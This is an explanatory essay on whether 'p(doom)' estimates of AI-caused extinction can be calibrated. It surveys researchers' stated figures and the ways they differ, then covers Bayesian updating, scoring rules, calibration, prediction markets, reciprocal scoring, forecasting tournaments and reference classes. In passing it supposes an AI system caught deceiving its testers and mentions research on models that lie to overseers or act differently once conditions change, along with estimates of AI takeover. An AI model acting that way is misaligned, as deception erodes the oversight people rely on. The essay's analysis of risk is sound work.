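# Can estimates of the probability of AI extinction, "p(doom)", be calibrated?

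## What a p(doom) figure says, and why people argue about it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably terrible outcome. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty. It spread in 2023, after AI researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of their field, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay that argues against using p(doom). Published figures run from 0% to more than 99%. Calibrating a probability means adjusting it to match how often the predicted events happen, and it is not obvious how to do that for an event that can happen only once.

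The argument over these figures reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

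Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three statements together as one warning, though they differ in outcome and deadline, and only Hubinger's gives a probability.

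Forlini (2026) counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post by September 10. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes the reaction mostly to timing, since the public had turned against data centers that year. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence of whether Hubinger's 10% is a good estimate.

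Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the suspicion about him but does less to answer the same suspicion about colleagues who stayed, although people with no stake in Anthropic have given similar warnings for years.

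### The named estimates

The estimates at the top of the range are above 95%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill the reporter. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the opening of the resulting profile, published in September 2025. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, says "above 95 percent", according to the magazine Arc. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure as high as 99.999999%, which leaves a one in a hundred million chance of survival. A note in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls even 99.999% "an insane degree of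 confidence".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, usually puts p(doom) at 10% to 20%. He gave that range in a 2025 interview reported by Fortune and again on CNN in August 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given an estimate of 10% to 25% by June 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That September he told an audience in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Before giving the number, he said of p(doom), "I really hate that term," according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

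Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, put the chance below 0.01% in April 2024. More recently he has said that any guess is a wild one, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). The Cosmos Institute's list puts the investor Marc Andreessen, now also a presidential adviser on science and technology, at 0%. In a June 2023 essay, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He argued that AI is not a living thing with an evolved drive to survive, and that people own and control it as they do any other technology. His 0% is therefore hardly an estimate, since he denies that there is a risk to estimate.

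The Cosmos Institute essay compares people who estimate p(doom) to cardiologists who study the same scans and put a patient's chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Nobody would call that a reasonable difference of opinion on a hard case. The analogy is a good criticism, but it assumes that everyone who states a p(doom) is estimating the probability of the same thing, and often they aren't.

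### Different outcomes, dates and conditions

The If Anyone Builds It page collects dated statements from researchers who all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The page is therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole thinks, but it is useful because it preserves the wording around each number.

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
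|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction or human suffering from badly made AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind, 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner, 2023 | About 20% | "Turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
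| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe out everyone | "An undefined time period" |

Christiano appears twice, and a reporter could accurately give either number as his p(doom). In the same list of his beliefs, he put the probability of AI taking over at 22% and the probability of most humans dying because of a takeover at 11%. The second figure is half the first, so he did not assume that a takeover would kill most humans.

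The outcome that a p(doom) figure refers to can easily change as the figure is repeated, as happened with Hinton's 10% to 20%. The Fortune report gives this range as the chance that AI systems "take over", while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. In 2024 Hinton also said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. The lower range was his overall view after allowing for the opinions of other experts who worry less.

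Amodei's 25% is even less clearly defined. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios defines as the chance that AI destroys humanity, Amodei gave the chance of things going very badly. He may have meant only extinction, or he may have included many other bad outcomes.

Risk researchers do have words for these distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. (Forecasting studies use a stricter threshold for catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of people.) Extinction would be existential, and so would a permanent dictatorship or a world in which humans survive but AI systems hold all the power. People use "doom" in several of these senses, sometimes within one conversation. A commenter on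 *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gives an invented example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will lose power. Bob says his is 5%, meaning that everyone will die, although he too thinks it very likely that humans will lose power. They go away believing that they disagree about the future.

The versions of p(doom) that King lists differ mainly in their time frame and conditions. A p(doom) can be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within a century or two. It can also be a conditional forecast, the chance that everyone dies *if* someone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of claim, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. Someone who accepts their 99.5% but thinks governments have an even chance of stopping anyone from building superintelligence would put the overall probability at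 about 50%, and the difference would come entirely from a view about politics.

The assumption that speakers most often leave unstated is what people will do about the danger. Christiano put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% as things stood, and at more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it, which would make a high p(doom) partly self-defeating. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the opposite effect, and object to any single p(doom) because one person may give a high figure believing that the world *can't* prevent a catastrophe and another believing that it can but *won't*. If the public confuses the two, they write, people may come to see a preventable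 disaster as inevitable and so fail to prevent it.

Clarifying definitions removes some of the spread in p(doom) figures, perhaps a lot of it, but not all. One of Christiano's readers put the chance of disaster above 95% if society failed to respond effectively. Christiano compared this with his own figure of 50% and concluded that, even allowing for loose wording, they really did disagree.

### What kind of number it is

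In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. The Cosmos Institute essay opens with Graunt, whose figure is a useful contrast to p(doom) because it is a frequency, a count of how often something happened among many similar cases. Anyone with the same registers could redo the sum and use the next year's deaths to check whether it still held.

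We know of no other civilizations that built superintelligence, so we can't calculate p(doom) from how often they went extinct. It is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes that AI will cause extinction. Subjective probabilities still have to follow rules. The chance of extinction by 2050 can't be higher than the chance of extinction by 2100, and the chances of extinction and survival by the same date must add up to 100%. But these rules only require a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, so one person can say 1% and another 90% without either breaking them.

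Many of the people who give these numbers say they are rough. Hinton told CNN that people who make such estimates, presumably including himself, are "just giving you their gut feeling." Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

Evidence is supposed to discipline gut feelings, and Bayes' rule describes how. A person starts with a prior, the probability they hold before taking a given piece of evidence into account. They then ask how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, a ratio known as the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

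new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose testers catch an AI system deceiving them, and two people agree this is three times as probable in a world where AI goes on to kill everyone as in a world where it doesn't. (The three is made up for this example.) One of them started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. The other started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Both have followed the rule exactly, and they are still 72 percentage points apart. Getting from LeCun's 0.01% to the bottom of Hinton's range would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Someone who starts at 0% could never learn that they were wrong, because zero times anything is zero. A person can still hold that view without contradicting themselves, so the Cosmos Institute goes too far in calling a p(doom) of 0% a logical impossibility.

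The other discipline is calibration, which is judged from a track record. If a forecaster says "17%" about several hundred different events and roughly 17% of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, and there is some reason to trust their next 17% forecast. Scoring formulas turn such a record into a grade. A single forecast can't show calibration. If someone puts doom at 30% and AI turns out well, they can say they gave that outcome a 70% chance, and if it turns out badly, there may be nobody alive to score the forecast.

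Inside an AI lab, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To the public, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The public is wrong to hear a measured failure rate but has reason to be alarmed, because a safety researcher who sincerely believes there is a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is reporting something serious, however the number was reached. Yudkowsky and Soares think people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards, but they also say that even 5% would more than justify shutting down the whole field.

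### Three claims that need separate answers

Critics of p(doom) tend to make several accusations at once, and the accusations call for different evidence.

The most common objection is that nobody can check the figures. Scribner says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Axios reported the researchers' statements but warned in the same article that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". The Cosmos Institute asks what outcome would show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong.

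Some critics say the figures mainly express what people already believed, or the group they belong to. Andreessen spoke of a "hysterical freakout" in an interview covered by Fortune (2023) and compared it to the Salem witch trials. King is on the other side of the argument and wants people to reduce the risk from AI, but he calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a password by which members of a subculture recognize each other. He thinks some people quote a high number to show that they belong. Critics who call the figures marketing make a similar accusation, but they think the motive is money rather than belief.

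The last claim is that serious safety work doesn't need a p(doom) figure. According to the Cosmos Institute, AI safety researchers already work on claims that can be proved wrong, such as the claim that a particular training method produces deceptive behavior, or that a model that passes its safety tests behaves differently once conditions change. The essay adds that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without first agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic.

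*Not Even Wrong* makes the first and last of these arguments together, but a figure can be useful even if nobody can check it. A legislature voting on a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders has proposed, needs some view of how likely disaster is, even if it has only guesses to go on. An uncheckable figure isn't necessarily partisan either. Hinton's public range is lower than his private impression because he gave weight to people who disagree with him, which someone reciting a creed wouldn't do, though this doesn't make the range accurate. Some partisan forecasts can be checked, as when a campaign manager predicts victory out of loyalty and the vote count then shows whether the prediction was right. And even if someone found a way to check p(doom) and the figures turned out to be free of ideology, an engineer testing whether a model lies to its overseers would probably run the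 same test.

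## What it takes to check a probability

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became known for grading the predictions of experts who had rarely been held accountable for them. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited, as Harford explains in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). This method works for elections, wars and epidemics, but Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

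### Scores that reward honesty

The most common grade for a forecast is the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Graders average the score over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some authors double these figures.)

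The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A perfect logarithmic score is 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and a worse one by reporting anything else. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

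q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so reporting a probability higher or lower than the one she believes makes her expected score worse. The logarithmic score has the same property.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible don't reward honest forecasts. For example, a rule could pay forecasters, in dollars, the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance would then expect 82 cents from answering 10% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) but 90 cents from answering 0%. Gneiting and Raftery reject this kind of linear score despite its "intuitive appeal".

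For rare events, the choice between the two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, matters. Suppose one person gives an event a 0.01% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.9998 and 0.9801, almost the same, although the first person thought the event a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are −9.2 and −4.6. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments about existential risk partly for this reason. They also like how it treats absolute certainty. Anyone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise their average.

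### Calibration curves and the number of forecasts they need

A score grades a whole record with one number. A calibration curve shows where the record goes wrong. To draw one, a researcher sorts a forecaster's predictions into groups by stated probability and works out what share of the events in each group happened. The stated probability goes on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Here is a hypothetical record:

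| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 50% | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |

This forecaster is overconfident when she feels nearly sure, since only 80% of the events she gave a 90% chance happened. The gaps between her forecasts and the results at 10% and 50% are small enough to be luck.

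A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in some city, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A colleague who correctly says 70% on a third of days and 10% on the rest is equally well calibrated but scores 0.13. The colleague's forecasts have more of what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which they say forecasters should maximize while staying calibrated.

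The 1% row matters most for p(doom). None of its 50 events occurred. If the events were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of seeing none would be 0.99 to the 50th power, or 61%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be only 0.5%, so the record is good evidence against a true rate of 10%. But it is no evidence against a true rate of 0.01%, which would produce the same record 99.5% of the time, and even a true rate of 3% would produce it 22% of the time. A true rate of 1% would look implausible by the usual statistical standard, a 5% chance of seeing no occurrences, only after about 300 independent events without one.

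Independence is also hard to achieve. Fifty forecasts about whether a war will spread to each of fifty countries may all turn out right or wrong together, in which case they are closer to one test than to fifty.

Extinction is a single event, so a calibration curve built from it would have only one point, at an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. No forecast between those values could fall on the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration. A forecaster may have a track record on other subjects, but that record alone can't show whether the forecaster's skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction.

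### What survival shows

Every year that passes without extinction is still some evidence. Its strength depends on how unlikely survival would be if a given estimate were right. If the risk is the same every year and the chance of extinction within ten years is p, the chance of surviving the first five is the square root of 1 − p. The right-hand column below instead assumes that the hazard rate (the risk per unit of time, given survival so far) doubles every year, while the ten-year chance of extinction stays at p.

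| Extinction risk over ten years | Chance of five quiet years, constant risk | Chance of five quiet years, risk doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 10% | 87% |

If the yearly risk is constant, five years without extinction favor an estimate of "0.5% in ten years" over "10% in ten years" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would now be at 51% to 49%. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 years without extinction. The same five years favor 0.5% over "99% in ten years" by a factor of about 10, which would move an even split to 91% to 9%.

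However, few people who worry about AI think the risk is constant. The danger they describe comes mostly from systems more capable than today's, so they expect most of the risk to come in later years. In the right-hand column, the person who says 99% expects a risk of less than 0.5% in the first year, about 7% in the fifth and 90% in the tenth. With this pattern of risk, five years without extinction count against that person's estimate by a factor of only 1.15, and they barely help distinguish an estimate of 10% from one of 0.5%.

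If the risk begins only when someone builds superintelligence, survival until then is equally likely on every view, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. Yudkowsky and Soares's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim of this kind, so survival up to now is no evidence against it.

Another problem is that people can only observe a past in which humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from how often they have happened. If one had recently ended all life on Earth, nobody would be here to study the record. The records that people can study will therefore tend to understate how often such disasters happen.

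The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for a way around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), prompted by fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early, before disaster arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's rather late formation to derive an upper limit of about one such disaster per billion years. Their argument works only for dangers that don't depend on what humans do or how advanced their technology is, so it can't put a limit on the risk from AI.

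Teruji Thomas challenges the larger claims about this problem in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and in some everyday cases survival is plainly evidence. Someone who drinks from an unlabeled bottle and wakes up the next morning has learned that it probably wasn't deadly poison, even though she couldn't have woken up to learn that it was. The factors of 1.05 and 10 are upper limits on the strength of the evidence from five quiet years, because they stand if the same reasoning holds for AI and shrink toward 1 if it doesn't.

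### Nobody can collect on a correct forecast

The Cosmos Institute essay contrasts p(doom) with bookmakers' odds and insurers' premiums. Bookmakers and insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to improve. The essay says that no market imposes such losses for a wrong p(doom). Someone could set up such a market, but it wouldn't work.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone within ten years. A trader who believes the chance is 30% should normally be willing to pay up to 30 cents for it, but this contract is worthless to her because she and the seller would both be dead when it paid out. She can profit by selling it, since she collects the price now and will never have to pay. Pessimists and optimists alike therefore want to sell, which pushes the price toward zero whatever they believe.

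The price may never reach zero, for an equally uninformative reason. To push it down from 5 cents, somebody has to put up 95 cents to get back $1 ten years later, a return of about 0.5% a year. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a savings account is a better deal. So the price might stay at 5 cents only because nobody thought it was worth correcting.

A pessimist could instead bet by borrowing $100 now and agreeing to repay more in ten years if everyone is still alive. Ignoring ordinary interest, someone who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to repay up to $111, and someone who puts it at 0.5% up to $100.50. The difference is about 1% a year, and the lender's doubts about getting the money back could easily change the terms by more than that. A bet like this could expose someone who claims 99% and won't promise to repay $10,000, but it is too imprecise to tell 10% from 0.5%.

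Scoring rules have the same problem. The proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score averages over both outcomes, but nobody can score a forecast after extinction. If a forecaster cares only about scores that somebody will live to read, her Brier score for giving extinction a probability of p is p², which is lowest at p = 0. She therefore does best by reporting 0%, even if she privately believes 50%.

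This matters for the largest attempt so far to get careful forecasts of extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether superforecasters, who are used to being scored on their forecasts, might give low answers for this reason, and whether experts might be answering to gain prestige. The organizers tried to avoid the problem by awarding most of the prize money for arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about other people's answers.

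### Paying forecasters to predict each other

That last kind of payment is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can settle in time, or ever. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records and splits them into separate teams. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median forecast. The organizer can therefore pay out the next day, even if the question is about the year 2100.

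At first sight this rewards conformity rather than truth. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the hoped-for answer in *Mantic Monday 11/15*: if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural place for them to meet. Karger and colleagues make this precise with a model. The truth is some number θ. Each forecaster gets a noisy reading of it, which becomes less noisy the harder she works, and then submits a forecast f. Her payoff is

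−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her guess about the truth and her guess about the others. The model assumes that everyone's readings center on the truth, so both guesses equal her own reading, and she reports it. A larger prize also gives her a reason to work harder.

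The game has other stable outcomes. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all do the work and say 500 million, but they could also all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 0 without doing any work. In each case, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. The paper proposes including at least one person who everyone knows will make the effort, which leaves the answer reached by doing the work as the only stable one.

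Private information is also a problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article that the other team probably hasn't seen does better by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and COVID cases in India. They told one group that prizes would depend on Brier scores, another (the reciprocal group) that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier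 group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. These results are good for the method, but the questions resolved within weeks and had plenty of past data behind them.

The paper's other study is less reassuring. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die of COVID and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research on real policies supported parts of the ranking and cast doubt on others, including the high rank of stay-at-home orders. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but COVID killed just under 379,000 Americans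 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Of the 19 people who answered a survey afterward, 7 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

Reciprocal scoring can't detect that kind of error. Suppose everyone's readings center on a number that is too low, because they have all read the same models or share the same optimism. They will all report numbers that are too low, match each other closely and win their prizes. The model assumes this doesn't happen, and nobody can test that assumption for a question about extinction. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 report that the method offers no objective truth, "only intersubjective truth".

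The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how well they predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the median among the fifth of them who best predicted other people's answers was 0.24%.

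That top fifth was only five people, which is weak support for concluding that better forecasters are less worried, or that the risk is low. Superforecasters also beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests they may know each other's views because they belong to a small community that has spent years comparing forecasts. Nobody has shown that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate over decades. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, all of them short-term. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," says Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about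 existential risks*. He allows that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

### Is p(doom) unfalsifiable?

The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* considers a probability useful if the world can correct it. Its title is the phrase the physicist Wolfgang Pauli used to dismiss a paper whose central claim no evidence could disprove. Graunt's figure passes this test, and so do estimates of how deadly COVID was. If an epidemiologist in early 2020 had said that it killed 10% of the people it infected, rather than 1%, hospital data would have shown the mistake. But if someone swaps one route to disaster for another and raises their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5%, no comparable data can show whether the new number is wrong.

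A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast is 0% or 100%. The essay calls a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire useful, though that number is compatible with both a ceasefire and no ceasefire. If forecasts had to be refutable by a single outcome, Andreessen's 0% would be the most scientific figure in the debate, because extinction would prove it false, and Hinton's 10% to 20% would fail the standard. That would be a strange result, since the essay singles out 0% as a mistake.

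The essay answers that the ceasefire forecast is credible because of the hundreds of other forecasts the same person has made. The charge then becomes one about calibration, and in that form it is right, because p(doom) belongs to no series of similar forecasts with known outcomes. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects to Hubinger's 10% on the same grounds, that no field has a track record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

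Still, the essay overstates its case when it says that no observation or outcome could settle whether a p(doom) of 95% or one of 50% is right. If two people give these estimates for the same deadline and humanity has survived when it arrives, the one who said 50% had given that outcome ten times the probability that the other had. That doesn't settle the matter, but it is considerable evidence against the 95% estimate. Very high estimates usually avoid this test because they have no date or apply only if someone builds superintelligence.

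A moderate probability is hard to refute even when it comes with a date. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade. If humanity survives to September 2036, that will favor a person who said 0.5% over Hubinger by only about 1.1 to one.

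## Choosing past cases to compare with AI extinction

To estimate how likely a new customer is to crash, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers crashed. If 500 of the 10,000 drivers in the customer's city had an accident last year, the base rate is 5%, and those 10,000 drivers are the reference class. The insurer can narrow the class by age or type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) suggests that a different choice of data might change such an estimate by 20%, which would still be accurate enough for an insurer.

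The choice of comparison class can change an estimate a lot. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer will crash this year. She is 22 and drives a Volvo, and 9% of the city's 22-year-olds crash each year but only 3% of its Volvo drivers do. There may be too few 22-year-old Volvo drivers to give a reliable rate, and if the insurer keeps adding details, such as her job, her eyesight and her street, the class soon contains nobody but her. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle the choice between age and car, because both classes have reliable statistics and neither is narrower in any useful sense. Philosophers call this difficulty in choosing a class the reference class problem.

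### Why subjective probabilities don't escape

Philosophers have usually treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Since p(doom) is a subjective probability, it might seem to be safe. But Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every useful interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem:

- The classical interpretation defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
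- The logical interpretation defines it as the support that evidence gives to a claim, so the answer depends on which evidence to include and how to describe it.
- The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so someone has to say whether the set-up is this driver, this driver in a Volvo, or this driver in a Volvo in the rain.

The subjective interpretation comes in two versions. The looser one requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, so the insurer doesn't need a reference class and can believe 0.001% or 60%. But then it's unclear why anyone should act on the number, and Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories. The stricter version requires beliefs to fit the evidence, for instance by matching known frequencies, so the insurer again has to choose between 9% and 3%. *Reference class problem and probabilities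 in the individual case* (2023) also argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts ought to constrain the belief.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. "9% given that she is 22" and "3% given that she drives a Volvo" are both true, so there is no puzzle about which is her real probability. But he concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which one to use.

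The Cosmos Institute essay applies the argument to p(doom). AI extinction might be a case of new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or an "unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence", and according to the essay there is no principled way to choose. The essay doesn't work out what probability each class would imply, though that probability depends heavily on the choice.

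### Four classes and their numbers

Several of the natural classes contain no extinctions at all, so a simple frequency would be 0%. Forecasters often avoid this with a rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the rule of succession. If an event has happened S times in n trials, then

chance that it happens in the next trial = (S + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, then updated on the data with Bayes' rule. If an event has not happened in n trials, this gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next one, which gets smaller as n grows but never reaches zero.

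The table uses Laplace's rule for every row except the two with real statistics, human survival and vertebrate species. The counts of inventions and prophecies are only illustrations, since they depend on which ones someone chooses to count.

| Reference class | Record | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | None in 200,000 years | Probably below 0.1% a century, almost certainly below 0.7% |
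| Major inventions | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| Inventions that might be able to kill everyone | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Vertebrate species in a world dominated by humans | About 543 of 29,400 since 1900 | 1.8% |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Prophecies of the end of the world | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |

**Human survival.** The figures in the top row come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which assumes a constant yearly risk μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that rate a probable upper limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

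Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the survivorship bias that Ćirković and colleagues described makes the risk look too low, by modeling how long a species takes to develop science. If humans typically died out within a thousand years, most of the few populations that survived to develop science would have done so quickly, and would have a short history. Our long history is therefore still good evidence that the risk is low. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of only 1.2. The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible.

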